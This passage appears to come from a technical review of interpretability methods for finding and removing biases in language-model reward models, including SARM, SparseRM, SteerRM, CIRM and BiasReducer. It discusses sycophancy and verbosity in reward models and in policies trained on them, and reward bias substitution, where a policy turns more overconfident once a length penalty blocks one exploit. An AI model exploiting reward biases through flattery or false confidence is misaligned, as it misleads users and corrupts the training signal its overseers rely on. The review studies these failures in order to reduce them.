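The version of SARM built on the lower half of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2. This was the highest score in Zhang and colleagues' own comparison, ahead of GPT-4.1 at 72.3, but the comparison left out many strong models. Malik and colleagues list SARM at 73.8, below 17 others.

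The more useful comparison is with Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model, which scored 71.8. Given the number of prompts in each domain, sampling error on the overall score is a little over 1 point, so SARM and Skywork's model score about the same. SARM has roughly half as many layers, which suggests that making the reward a sum of features reduced accuracy little, if at all. The cleanest comparison would be with a reward model that has the same lower layers and an ordinary final layer, but Zhang and colleagues don't report one.

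They replaced the trained SAE encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, and the score fell by 5.2 points to 68.4. They conclude that SARM benefits from the structured, interpretable features in the SAE and not just from the extra parameters. The fall is well outside sampling error, but almost half of it came from the ties domain, which has only 102 prompts. The score there dropped from 79.6 to 64.9. The random layer still scored 88.9 on safety, compared with 91.3 for the SAE, and it did slightly better than the SAE on mathematics.

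Trained features are useful, but a reward model can get most of its accuracy without them. Even when features start out as arbitrary mixtures, the rest of the network can adapt to them and make good predictions. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a reward model's features have clear meanings.

### How readable 192 features are

Zhang and colleagues describe each reward as traceable to a small number of interpretable features. Their stated ratios give the actual number. The SAE has 16 times as many features as its input vector has numbers, and the number of active features is 3/64 of the vector's length. For the larger Llama model, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, this means

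4,096 × 16 = 65,536 features, of which 4,096 × 3/64 = 192 are active on each answer.

Only 0.3% of the features are active for a given answer, but a reader would still need 192 descriptions to account for its reward, and up to 384 to explain why one answer scored higher than another. The active features surely contribute unequally, and ten of them might explain most of the reward, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how concentrated the contributions are. If the contributions were equal, the top ten would explain about 5% of the reward.

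A more readable version of the reward model seems possible with little loss in performance. In tests on the smaller Llama model, reducing the number of active features from 144 to 48 lowered the RewardBench 2 score only from 62.5 to 62.0. An auditor would have a third as many features to read, which would be worth the half-point drop.

More seriously, training may change what the features mean. The SAE's encoder was trained on the original language model's activations, and it stays fixed while preference training changes the layers that produce them. Nothing in preference training rewards the network for keeping the features' original meanings. Suppose a feature was originally active on apologies. If the layers below learn to produce the same activation pattern for any answer that annotators disliked, the feature will become active on those answers too, even though the encoder hasn't changed.

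GPT-4o wrote its descriptions from texts that activated the features in the finished reward model, so they describe the features as they were after training. But the features might have become less coherent during training. The evidence on this is weak because GPT-4o wrote each description and rated how well the examples fitted it in the same step, without having to predict the feature's activity on new text. The low learning rate may have limited how much the features changed. Comparing each feature's activity on the same texts before and after training would measure the change.

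An existing reward model can also have its score broken down into features without being rebuilt. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, uses the fact that most reward models end in a single layer of weights. If w is that layer's weight vector and each feature i has activity fᵢ and direction dᵢ, then

r ≈ f₁(w · d₁) + f₂(w · d₂) + … + a constant.

This is only approximate because the SAE doesn't fully reconstruct the activations. *IR³* (2026) describes a similar "scorecard" and trains the SAE to reduce errors that affect the reward in particular, much as Riggs and Brinkmann had suggested. SARM's sum is exact because it uses the features directly, without reconstructing the original vector.

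An exact sum also avoids a problem that Nadaf found in two ordinary reward models. The share of the reward that the formula assigned to each part of the network did not predict how much the reward changed when Nadaf altered that part (correlations of −0.26 and −0.03). Later layers can compensate for a change in an earlier one, but SARM has no layers after its features.

### SparseRM, a version for small datasets

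*SparseRM* uses SAE features to train a reward model from very few labels. The language model and its SAE, a public one already trained by other researchers, stay fixed. The method finds the 128 features that are active more often in preferred answers than in rejected ones, and the 128 with the opposite tendency. It measures how far the model's activation vector points along the direction of each of these 256 features, and a small network turns the measurements into a score.

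SparseRM used Google's Gemma 2 model and about 1,000 labelled pairs per task. It chose the right answer in 94.4% of safety pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 93.6% of truthfulness pairs. It matched or beat most reward models trained on the same data while training less than 1% as many parameters.

The choice of features contributed little to this accuracy. SparseRM still scored 93.0% and 90.7% when random directions replaced the chosen features. A network that used the full activation vector scored 94.7% and 93.6%, so the SAE did not improve accuracy. The researchers argue that it makes the reward model more robust. They used a policy to generate its own preference pairs, removed those where the reward model's preference differed from the intended label, and trained the policy on the rest. On safety, the trained policy assigned a higher probability to the better answer in 79.9% of pairs after filtering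 with SparseRM, 78.7% after filtering with the full vector, and 78.1% without filtering. SparseRM's advantage over the full vector amounts to 12 of the 1,000 test pairs. The differences on the other two tasks were in the same direction but even smaller.

SparseRM measures the effect on a policy, which neither SAFER nor SARM does, but it is harder to interpret than SARM. A vector can point partly along a feature's direction even when the feature is inactive, so the feature's description may not apply to the number SparseRM uses. The small network then mixes all 256 numbers, so no feature has a single weight. Sun and colleagues say that SARM and SparseRM both require building a new reward model, so they looked for a way to remove format bias from existing ones.

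### Looking for safety and finding it

Both SAFER and SARM are better at confirming expected preferences than at revealing unexpected ones. SAFER's first step could in principle reveal surprises, because the contrast formula picks out any feature that differs between preferred and rejected answers. But SAFER then uses GPT-4o ratings to remove features that are not about safety, which the researchers say filters out "spurious patterns that are unrelated to safety". That makes sense for cleaning safety data, but these patterns may be the most valuable result for an audit, since they are qualities that helped answers win for no good reason. The researchers don't say what these patterns were.

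Zhang and colleagues list ten of SARM's features, five that raise the reward and five that lower it. Those that raise it concern mathematics, programming, ethics, guidance and advice, while those that lower it all concern insults, crime, violence or other harm. A developer could have predicted all ten without looking inside the model.

Some of SARM's features may respond to how answers end, which would not be surprising because SARM scores an answer from its last token alone. The feature for ethical considerations, with a weight of +0.000706, is active on "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." The examples for guidance and support include "Take care!" and another offer of further help, and one of the examples for general advice ends with "Happy reading!" Two of the three examples for calculations and programming end with a boxed final answer. If these features do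 respond to endings, their weights may partly reward polite ones, much as GPT-J's reward model favoured "Thank you. No problem!" Adding a friendly closing line to a few hundred answers and scoring them again would be an easy test, but Zhang and colleagues don't report trying it.

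## Removing a preference for Markdown: SteerRM

SteerRM, which Sun and colleagues at Peking University released in March 2026, reduces format bias in an existing reward model. It edits the model's activations while the model scores an answer, without changing the weights. Someone has to identify the bias first, since SteerRM does not search for unknown ones.

### Finding the features that respond to Markdown

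The method starts with pairs of answers that differ only in their markup. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini write a question and a Markdown answer, then delete the markup without changing any words. After removing near-duplicates and badly formatted pairs, they kept 500 pairs, split evenly between code, mathematics, reasoning and everyday chat. Matching the wording is an advantage over counting bold markers in ordinary answers, because longer answers tend to have more markers. When Wang and colleagues examined how their reweighting treated headings and bullet points, most of the apparent effect disappeared among pairs of similar length.

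The SAEs came from Llama Scope, a public collection that other researchers had trained on the Llama 3.1 8B language model, with 131,072 features per layer. For each feature, Sun and colleagues averaged the activity over all tokens in an answer and subtracted the plain version's average from the Markdown version's. Over the 500 pairs, this difference has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. They rescaled both to run from 0 to 1 across all the layers they searched, then computed

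score = μ / (σ + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In an invented example with ε = 0.01, a feature with μ = 0.8 and σ = 0.4 scores 0.8/0.41 = 1.95. A feature with μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.1 scores 0.5/0.11 = 4.5, so it ranks higher because it responds to Markdown more consistently.

SteerRM selects the ten highest-scoring features that are more active on Markdown than on plain text. At each layer that contains one of them, it runs the SAE, sets the chosen features to zero, and passes the SAE's reconstruction to the next layer in place of the original vector. This adds 10–15% overhead to scoring.

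The chosen features make sense when one reads the text that activates them. Feature 10175 in layer 3 activates on the double asterisks that mark bold type, and feature 49738 in layer 1 activates on headings and code blocks. Their published descriptions, written by GPT-4o mini, are much less helpful. The first feature is described as "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts", and the second feature's description is about software installation. An auditor searching the descriptions for "bold" or "Markdown" would have missed both features.

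### A gain on Hard and a loss on Easy

Sun and colleagues tested SteerRM on six reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B. On RM-Bench's Hard split, where the wrong answer has the richer style, accuracy rose by 7.3 points on average, with gains from 3.4 to 10.3. Accuracy fell by 5.1 points on the Easy split, where the right answer has the richer style, and by about 1 point on Normal, where the styles match. Overall accuracy rose by less than half a point on average and fell in two models.

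The Skywork reward model shows how these changes combine.

| Skywork | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.9 | 74.9 | 47.3 | 70.3 |
| With SteerRM | 83.9 | 74.1 | 56.5 | 71.5 |

The overall score is the mean of the three splits, so the change is (−5.0 − 0.8 + 9.2) / 3, or about 1.1 points (1.2 in the rounded scores).

Some loss on Easy is a sign that the edit works. A reward model with format bias gets some Easy pairs right only because the correct answer has the headings. Without the bias, it would guess on those pairs and get about half of them wrong. If style had no influence, Easy would fall to the level of Normal and Hard would rise to it. The gap between Skywork's Easy and Hard scores shrank from 41.6 to 27.4 points, so SteerRM removed only about a third of it, and Sun and colleagues overstate the result when they write that suppressing the features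 "eliminates format-based differences".

Length explains part of what remains. The Hard score combines three comparisons, in which the wrong answer is longer, has added Markdown, or both. SteerRM was not designed to affect the comparison where the wrong answer is only longer. Separate scores would show how much format bias is left, but Sun and colleagues report only the combined score.

The loss on Normal can't be explained this way, because neither answer has a stylistic advantage there. The loss is small, but all six models show it, and SteerRM may do harm that RM-Bench doesn't measure. One of Wang and colleagues' reweighting schemes had almost the same effect on RM-Bench scores as SteerRM had on those of Tulu, another of the six models. Hard rose by 10.2 points (10.3 for SteerRM), Easy fell by 5.6 (5.5) and overall accuracy rose by 1.7 (1.6). The same scheme lost 4.3 points on RewardBench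 2, a test that Sun and colleagues did not run.

The size of the gain depends heavily on which features are in the top ten. When Sun and colleagues used 1,000 pairs to choose them, nine of the ten stayed the same and Skywork's gain on Hard was 6.8 points instead of 9.2. With 100 pairs, six stayed the same and the gain was 1.4. Their claim that results are comparable from 100 pairs upwards is true of overall accuracy (70.6 against 71.5) but not of the bias they set out to remove.

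The SAE's reconstruction error could also affect the scores, independently of the chosen features. In the layers Sun and colleagues used, replacing one layer's activations with their reconstruction changed Skywork's reward by 0.65 to 1.14 on average, and a reward gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% probability that one answer is preferred. If reconstruction is less accurate for Markdown than for plain text, it could shift preferences by itself. Sun and colleagues don't report a control that reconstructs the activations without zeroing any features. The run with 100 pairs is a partial substitute, because it also replaced activations with reconstructions and no split moved by more than 1.4 points. Most of the 9.2-point gain therefore probably comes from zeroing the features, although the two runs may have edited different layers.

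### Gemma and politeness

SteerRM also worked with a separate public set of SAEs on GRM, a reward model built on Google's Gemma 2. The Hard score rose from 39.1 to 44.8, the Easy score fell from 87.6 to 83.3, and the Normal score hardly changed.

Sun and colleagues also tested the method on a politeness bias. They took 200 plain-text pairs from RM-Bench's mathematics and code questions and had GPT-4.1 mini add phrases such as "glad to help" to the wrong answers. Skywork's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 61.0%, a loss of nine pairs. They then looked for politeness features in the same way as for Markdown and zeroed them, which raised accuracy to 66.0%, a gain of ten pairs. They don't report the edited model's accuracy on the original pairs, so we can't tell whether the edit reduced the politeness bias or slightly improved the model in general.

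### Detecting Markdown and rewarding it

Most of the 100 highest-scoring features were in layers 1–3, with some in layer 0. Sun and colleagues conclude that reward models encode format bias in their early layers, but it would be more accurate to say that the early layers encode the formatting and the bias arises from how the later layers use that information. The SAEs come from a language model that gives no rewards, so the ability to detect bold type existed before any preference training.

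The transfer test supports this reading. Sun and colleagues took the ten features they had chosen on Skywork and zeroed them in the other five reward models. For each model, the table compares the resulting changes, in percentage points, with those from zeroing features chosen on that same model.

| Reward model | Own features: Easy | Own: Hard | Own: overall | Skywork's features: Easy | Skywork's: Hard | Skywork's: overall |
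|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRM | −6.7 | +7.4 | −0.4 | −11.9 | +8.6 | −2.2 |
| URM | −5.6 | +7.3 | +0.3 | −11.2 | +14.2 | +0.6 |
| Base-RM | −4.2 | +3.4 | −0.7 | −13.1 | +1.3 | −5.0 |
| Instruct-RM | −3.6 | +6.3 | +0.7 | −14.8 | +8.2 | −2.2 |
| Tulu | −5.5 | +10.3 | +1.6 | −37.7 | +28.4 | −6.5 |

Hard accuracy rose in all five models, so the features transfer. But in four of the five, overall accuracy fell by at least 2 points. Tulu is the extreme case. Its accuracy rose from 33.9 to 62.3 on Hard and fell from 91.9 to 54.2 on Easy. It now did better when the right answer had the plainer formatting, so the edit had reversed its preference. If the edit had only hidden the markup, the Easy and Hard scores would have moved towards each other without crossing. Tulu's accuracy on Normal also fell, from 73.8 to 63.4, which suggests that the edit damaged its judgement of content.

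Sun and colleagues suggest that Tulu uses these features to assess clarity and structure. That could explain why Tulu lost the most, but not why every model lost more on Easy with Skywork's features than with its own. One possible reason is that the score measures only how a feature responds to Markdown, not how it affects the reward. Two features can respond equally strongly to bold type while only one affects a given model's reward. Riggs and Brinkmann ranked features by their effect on reward. Using matched pairs to make a shortlist and then ablating each feature on it would combine the two approaches with little work, and might avoid failures like Tulu's.

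### Whether the repair needs an SAE

Sun and colleagues claim that effective debiasing requires breaking activations into sparse features. As evidence, they compare SteerRM with a simpler method that computes the average difference between Markdown and plain activations at each target layer and subtracts it from every answer's activations. On Skywork, the simpler method raised Hard accuracy to 81.5 but lowered Easy to 20.8 and Normal to 54.0. Across the six models, it reduced overall accuracy to between 47.6 and 59.5, close to guessing.

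The simpler method was a poor baseline because it subtracts the same vector from both answers, which leaves the difference between them unchanged. Suppose the first of two numbers represents Markdown, and the activations are (3, 2) for the Markdown answer and (1, 2) for the plain one. Subtracting the average difference, (2, 0), gives (1, 2) and (−1, 2), which are still two apart. Later layers then receive a negative Markdown value for the plain answer, which may never have occurred in training. Subtracting at several layers makes this worse, because each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so later subtractions remove much of the same shift again.

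A projection removes from each answer only as much of the direction as that answer contains:

h′ = h − α(p · h)p,

where h is the activation vector, p is the direction scaled to length 1, and α is the strength. With p = (1, 0) and α = 1, both answers in the example become (0, 2), and the difference in Markdown is gone.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested this kind of projection on the final layer of five reward models, without an SAE. It reduced biases involving length, answer position and expressions of uncertainty, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1 to 69.3 at worst. It did not work well on sycophancy, and they did not test Markdown. They also found that an edit can help at one strength and hurt at another. In one experiment, they measured whether a reward model preferred confident wording more when the answer was correct. For Instruct-RM,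 which is also in the table above, the correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.33 at half strength and fell to 0.10 at full strength. Testing only at full strength, as Sun and colleagues did with the competing method, would have made the projection look harmful.

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, edited the same Skywork reward model, which allows a more direct comparison. They collected flawed legal and policy answers that the model had scored too highly, found the directions that separated these from good answers, and subtracted those directions from the final layer's weights. They tuned the strength of the subtraction for each model and chose 1.1 for Skywork, slightly more than full removal. Accuracy on RM-Bench Hard rose from 54.7 to 61.2. These figures average over prompts, while Sun and colleagues average over the four domains. Recalculated by domain, HARVE's scores are 49.0 and 58.4,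 a gain of 9.3 points, compared with 9.2 for SteerRM.

HARVE's result is strong evidence that a gain of this size does not require an SAE. It does not show that HARVE is the better method, because Liu and colleagues used RM-Bench results when choosing the strength and did not report Easy or Normal scores. No one has yet tested a tuned projection built from SteerRM's own 500 pairs and applied at the same early layers. Until someone does, the best argument for the SAE is that a developer can see what each of the ten features responds to before removing it.

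### CIRM, an edit to single neurons

In April 2026, Shinoda and colleagues proposed CIRM, another method that works while the reward model runs. It edits neurons, the individual numbers a network computes, instead of SAE features. On 500 examples from RewardBench, they measured five surface qualities of each answer, such as its length and its number of bold markers. They found the neurons whose activity rose or fell most closely with each measure and fixed those neurons at their median values, which worked better than fixing them at zero. Unlike an SAE feature, which is zero on most text, a neuron may rarely be zero.

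Shinoda and colleagues found most of these neurons in the early layers of both reward models they studied. Because they searched all the layers, this strengthens the finding about where reward models detect formatting.

They also tested a plain length penalty, which subtracts 0.001 from the reward for every character. The table shows changes on RM-Bench in percentage points. The two studies used different versions of GRM, both built on the same small Gemma model.

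| Method | Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteerRM | Skywork (Llama) | −5.0 | −0.8 | +9.2 | +1.2 | Sun and colleagues |
| Length penalty | FsfairX (Llama) | −6.0 | +1.4 | +9.7 | +1.7 | Shinoda and colleagues |
| CIRM | FsfairX (Llama) | +0.5 | 0.0 | −0.8 | −0.1 | Shinoda and colleagues |
| SteerRM | GRM (Gemma) | −4.3 | −0.1 | +5.7 | +0.4 | Sun and colleagues |
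| Length penalty | GRM (Gemma) | −2.7 | +0.1 | +5.6 | +1.0 | Shinoda and colleagues |
| CIRM | GRM (Gemma) | −0.5 | +0.4 | +1.9 | +0.6 | Shinoda and colleagues |

CIRM largely avoided the loss on Easy, but mainly because it changed so little. It didn't help on FsfairX, perhaps because the tuning procedure selected only 1,900 neurons, compared with 21,500 in GRM. The length penalty gained about as much as SteerRM on Hard and slightly more overall, without needing access to the model's activations. RM-Bench's splits mix length with Markdown, so a method that corrects only one of them can score well.

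Unlike SteerRM, CIRM has been tested by training policies. Shinoda and colleagues had each reward model pick the best and worst of five answers to about 60,000 prompts, then tuned two language models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, on those choices with DPO. Before tuning, Gemma used an average of 14.8 bold markers per answer on a set of test questions. Tuning with plain GRM raised this to 21.2, and CIRM reduced it only to 20.1. The length penalty reduced it to 18.3, but it also lowered Llama's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the tuned Llama's answers to its own 47% of the time with plain GRM, 50% with CIRM and 40% with the length penalty. After adjustment for length, the rate was higher with the penalty (44%) than with CIRM (42%).

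### The layers that borrowed SAEs can't cover

Sun and colleagues searched only layers 0–9 of the 32 in each Llama model. Beyond layer 9, the SAEs' reconstruction error on Skywork grew by orders of magnitude, and using the reconstructions changed the reward erratically. They think preference training changed the later layers so much that SAEs trained on the original language model no longer fit them. But they also report in their appendix that the errors on the reward model closely match those on the original model, and if so, preference training can't be the main cause. Riggs and Brinkmann trained SAEs directly on their reward model and still got worse results in the later layers, so depth is probably part of the problem.

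This limit matters little for removing Markdown, which the network detects early, but it matters much more for an audit. Flattery and overconfidence depend on the meaning of whole passages, which networks tend to work out in later layers. Preference training is also most likely to have created new representations in those layers, and SAEs trained on the original model would have had no examples from which to learn features for them. SAFER could examine deeper layers because it trained its own SAE on the reward model. An auditor who used borrowed SAEs and found nothing suspicious in layers 0–9 would have checked how the reward model represents the surface form of a text, but very little of how it turns that into a score.

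## Length, confidence and sycophancy: BiasReducer

BiasReducer, which Liu and colleagues released in September 2026, changes only the weights of a reward model's final layer, whereas SteerRM edits the early layers. Some of the same researchers had already edited the final layer's weights in HARVE. BiasReducer adds features trained to represent named qualities and a rule for choosing different edits for each dataset.

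### Features with assigned meanings

The method covers seven qualities: length, verbosity (needless detail or repetition), formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. For each of about 54,000 Skywork preference pairs, Liu and colleagues take the vectors that reach the reward model's final layer and subtract the rejected answer's vector from the preferred one's. They then train an encoder and decoder to reconstruct these differences. As in WIMHF, the activities can be positive or negative.

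Each quality gets its own feature, unlike in an ordinary SAE, and extra terms in the training loss push the feature into that role. One term uses natural differences between answers. For example, the length feature's activity should rise with the difference in word count and follow it more closely than any other feature does. Another uses rewritten answers. When a rewrite makes an answer longer, the length feature has to move in the right direction. An eighth feature absorbs whatever all the rewrites have in common, so that traces of the rewriting don't end up in the named features.

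On held-out pairs, the named features had an average correlation of 0.55 with the text measurements. Liu and colleagues also trained an ordinary SAE on the same pairs, picked the best-matching feature for each quality afterwards, and got 0.26. Both kinds of supervision helped. Without the natural differences, the correlation fell to 0.17, and without the rewrites, the features moved in the right direction 75% of the time instead of 99%. A correlation of 0.55 accounts for 30% of the variance, so a feature named "confidence" is only a rough measure of confidence.

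The encoder is hardly sparse, so Liu and colleagues' term "SAE-style" is fair. It has 128 to 256 features, depending on the reward model, and half of them are active at once. When only a quarter were active, the multi-edit version's gains fell by a third on one benchmark and by more than half on the other two.

### From a feature to an edit

Write h for the vector that reaches the final layer, w for that layer's weights, and z for a named feature's activity on an answer. The covariance C = Cov(h, z) describes how each number in h tends to change as the feature becomes more active. Because the reward is w · h plus a constant, the covariance between the reward and the feature is w · C. The edit is

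w′ = w − λ × (w · C) / (C · C) × C.

Taking the dot product of both sides with C gives w′ · C = (1 − λ)(w · C). A strength of λ = 0.5 therefore halves the reward's covariance with the feature, λ = 1 removes it, and λ = 1.5 reverses its sign and halves its size. Suppose w = (2, 1) and C = (1, 1), so w · C = 3. With λ = 1, the new weights are (0.5, −0.5) and the covariance is 0. With λ = 1.5, they are (−0.25, −1.25) and the covariance is −1.5. If the feature were answer length, the reward would then tend to fall as answers got longer.

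For each quality, the method tries twelve strengths from 0.125 to 2. It keeps the one that changes rewards the most while lowering accuracy on 13,172 held-out Skywork pairs by at most two points. Because this rule favors the largest change, the edit may go well past the point where rewards stop depending on the quality.

The decoder also provides a direction for each feature, but using that direction in place of C raised accuracy by only about half a point on each benchmark. The feature is therefore useful mainly for measuring the quality, while the covariance supplies the direction. The encoder may not be necessary, since all seven qualities have a text measurement such as word count, and one could compute the covariance of h with that measurement directly. Liu and colleagues don't report trying this.

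BiasReducer chooses edits for a new dataset by ranking the qualities twice, once by how strongly the reward varies with the feature on the new answers and once by how much the edit would change the rewards. It adds the two ranks and starts with the quality that has the lowest total. If sycophancy ranks second and first (total 3) and length ranks first and third (total 4), it edits sycophancy first. The single-edit version makes only that edit. The multi-edit version continues down the list and combines up to four edits, as long as together they stay within the two-point budget.

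This rule needs the new answers and their rewards but no labels, so it provides no way to check whether a quality should influence the reward. If longer answers won in a dataset because they were more complete, length would still rank high and the method would edit it. The only safeguard is the accuracy budget, which applies to Skywork pairs, not to the new dataset.

### Results on five reward models

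Liu and colleagues compared BiasReducer with two kinds of retraining, using five reward models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The first kind used RRM, a published method that builds additional preference pairs from existing ones. The second fine-tuned each reward model on rewritten answers that varied the same named qualities. The table shows average accuracy, and random guessing would score 50% on each benchmark.

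| Method | RM-Bench Hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward models | 52.5 | 32.8 | 67.0 |
| Retraining, RRM | 56.7 | 37.6 | 71.6 |
| Retraining on rewrites | 54.5 | 37.0 | 70.5 |
| BiasReducer, one edit | 58.7 | 48.5 | 73.0 |
| BiasReducer, up to four edits | 60.8 | 50.8 | 73.9 |

The multi-edit version gained 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points, more than either kind of retraining. The comparison somewhat favours BiasReducer, because its edits were selected with access to the test answers (though not their labels). Liu and colleagues also applied RRM to finished reward models instead of training new ones with it, which put RRM at a disadvantage. Even so, RRM did better on JudgeBiasBench for two of the five models.

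After the edits, accuracy on RM-Bench Hard was still below chance on chat (44.8%), code (43.7%) and mathematics (48.0%), but 89.8% accuracy on safety raised the average. Liu and colleagues don't report the Easy and Normal splits, so it is unknown whether the edits lowered accuracy on them. SteerRM and the plain length penalty both lost points on Easy.

JudgeBiasBench tests seven superficial qualities, including some on BiasReducer's list, such as length and sycophancy, and some that are not, such as appeals to authority and emotional tone. Separate scores for each quality would show whether the edits also help with the unlisted ones, but the paper gives only the average.

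### How Arena-StyleConflict was put together

The largest gain came on a test that Liu and colleagues built from 1,000 pairs of answers in Arena's votes. In each pair, the voter chose the shorter answer, and the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much Markdown. A rule that always picked the shorter answer would therefore score 100%.

Selecting pairs by their outcome also lowers the score of a good reward model. Suppose 70% of voters would prefer the longer of two answers because it explains more. The votes of the other 30% can enter the benchmark, and a reward model that scores the longer answer higher gets all of them wrong. The original score of 32.8% is therefore partly a result of the selection and overstates how biased the models were.

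The benchmark also leaves out the pairs where a preference for length gives the right answer. If the longer answer is right in 60% of pairs, an 18-point gain on the other 40% adds 7.2 points to overall accuracy, and a 12-point loss on the 60% would cancel it. Reporting accuracy on both groups would show whether overall accuracy improved, without any new training.

Some results suggest that the edits overshoot. On Skywork's Qwen model, the single edit gained 4.0 points at λ = 1, where the reward stops rising with the length feature, and 16.4 points at the strength the method chose. About three quarters of the gain therefore came from editing past that point. The multi-edit version also went past it, with a length edit of strength 1.5 for this model. Some real preference for length may remain at λ = 1, since the feature tracks length imperfectly. But the shorter answer always wins on this test,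 so a reward model that penalizes long answers scores just as well as one that has no length bias.

An experiment by Fein and colleagues makes overshooting a practical concern. They had reward models choose between a right and a wrong answer to each of a set of school mathematics problems, then expanded the right answer from about 170 words to 480 without changing its result. Accuracy fell from 79% to 68% for Skywork's smallest Qwen model and from 85% to 71% for a larger one. Both belong to the same series as the model that scored 22.9% on Arena-StyleConflict. The series may favour length in chat and penalise it in mathematics. If so, an edit that helps in one could do harm in the other.

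### Verbosity, sycophancy and quality in tuned policies

Liu and colleagues also tuned two small language models, so BiasReducer has the strongest of the four grades of evidence. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model being trained writes several answers to each prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average. The reward model was Mistral-7B, with or without the edits. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged answers to 100 new prompts, rating their quality from 1 to 10 and marking those that were needlessly long or sycophantic.

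| Policy | Reward model | Quality | Needlessly long | Sycophantic | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Before tuning | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| Qwen3 4B | Original | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| Qwen3 4B | Edited | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Before tuning | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Original | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Edited | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

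The original reward model made both policies wordier, and the edits prevented most or all of that increase without lowering quality. The edits also reduced the number of sycophantic answers, from 8 to 4 in one policy and from 11 to 3 in the other, but these counts are small. In best-of-N selection, where the reward model picked one of 256 answers, the edits reduced the share of needlessly long picks from 65% to 59% for Qwen and from 74% to 62% for Llama.

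Mistral-7B was a favourable choice for these tests because its score on Arena-StyleConflict had risen by 36 points. The other four models gained 13.5 points on average, so their edits might change a policy less.

### What a list of names leaves out

Naming the qualities in advance made the edits more effective. When Liu and colleagues used features from the ordinary SAE instead, the average gains were 5.0, 7.4 and 1.1 points. Naming them also lets a developer know what each edit is for without having to interpret feature descriptions.

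BiasReducer cannot find a bias that is missing from its list. It would have had no feature for GPT-J's penalty on web addresses or its reward for "Thank you. No problem!" The encoder also learns between 120 and 248 other features, some of which may well respond to qualities that nobody expected, but the method uses them only to reconstruct the vectors. Describing these features, as Movva and colleagues did with theirs, would make the same encoder useful for discovering unlisted biases.

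An edit can also affect more than the bias it is named after. On GRM-8B, the sycophancy edit alone raised accuracy by 11.0 points on RM-Bench Hard and 11.5 on Arena-StyleConflict, which are both about length and formatting. The gain was only 3.1 points on JudgeBiasBench, which includes sycophancy. This is probably because C picks up everything that tends to accompany the feature. If flattering answers are usually longer, the sycophancy edit also reduces the reward model's preference for length.

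### Sycophancy in five reward models

Fein and colleagues measured sycophancy more directly, as agreement with a user's stated answer. They took multiple-choice questions from four datasets and kept those where a reward model scored the right option highest. They then added a line to the prompt in which the user suggests an answer. Ideally, the reward model would agree with every right suggestion and no wrong ones.

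| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong user | Agrees with a right user |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Instruct-RM (Llama, 8B) | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork (Qwen, 0.6B) | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork (Llama, 8B) | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork (Qwen, 8B) | 23.7% | 95.9% |

All five models were sycophantic. Fein and colleagues tried to correct this with the projection that had worked for length and hedging. They found the direction that separates agreeing answers from disagreeing ones and removed it from the final layer's input. For the larger Qwen model on one dataset, agreement with wrong users fell from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions that the model had originally got wrong, its agreement with users who had the right answer also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. For Instruct-RM on mathematics problems, agreement with wrong users rose from 75.6% to 88.7%, while agreement with right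 ones fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

Another test suggests why. A linear classifier trained on the reward models' vectors easily distinguished verbose answers from concise ones (AUC of 0.84 to 1.00) and hedged answers from direct ones (0.81 to 1.00). It was much worse at distinguishing agreement with a wrong user from agreement with a right one (0.49 to 0.77). The two can be worded identically, since whether agreement is sycophantic depends on whether the user is right. Removing the direction for agreement therefore removes both kinds of agreement.

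BiasReducer's sycophancy edit is also a linear change at the final layer, so it may have the same problem. Its better policy results don't rule this out, because Liu and colleagues did not test whether the policies still accepted corrections from users who were right. The judge checked for flattery and for agreement with false or unsupported claims.

### When one bias replaces another

Successfully correcting a bias can still make the policy worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to tune a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on rewards from Skywork's Llama model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens and ran each setting four times. To measure confidence, they prompted the policy to answer trivia questions and state the probability that each answer was right.

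| | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Trivia accuracy (TriviaQA) | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy became less accurate on open questions and slightly more confident. Sycophancy did not change significantly. Tuning without a penalty did not change accuracy or confidence, so the penalty caused both changes.

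Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Once length no longer increases reward, training pushes harder on other qualities that the reward model scores highly. Independent evidence from Fein and colleagues supports this explanation. When they added "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers, the accuracy of this same reward model dropped by 27 points. Hedging therefore already lowered the policy's reward, and the length penalty discouraged it further.

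The evidence for a shift towards confidence is weaker than the evidence of damage. The gap between stated confidence and trivia accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43, and 15 of those points came from lower accuracy. The runs also varied a lot, with a 95% interval of 29% to 52% for accuracy under the strongest penalty. Some of the drop in accuracy may be a direct effect of the penalty that has little to do with confidence.

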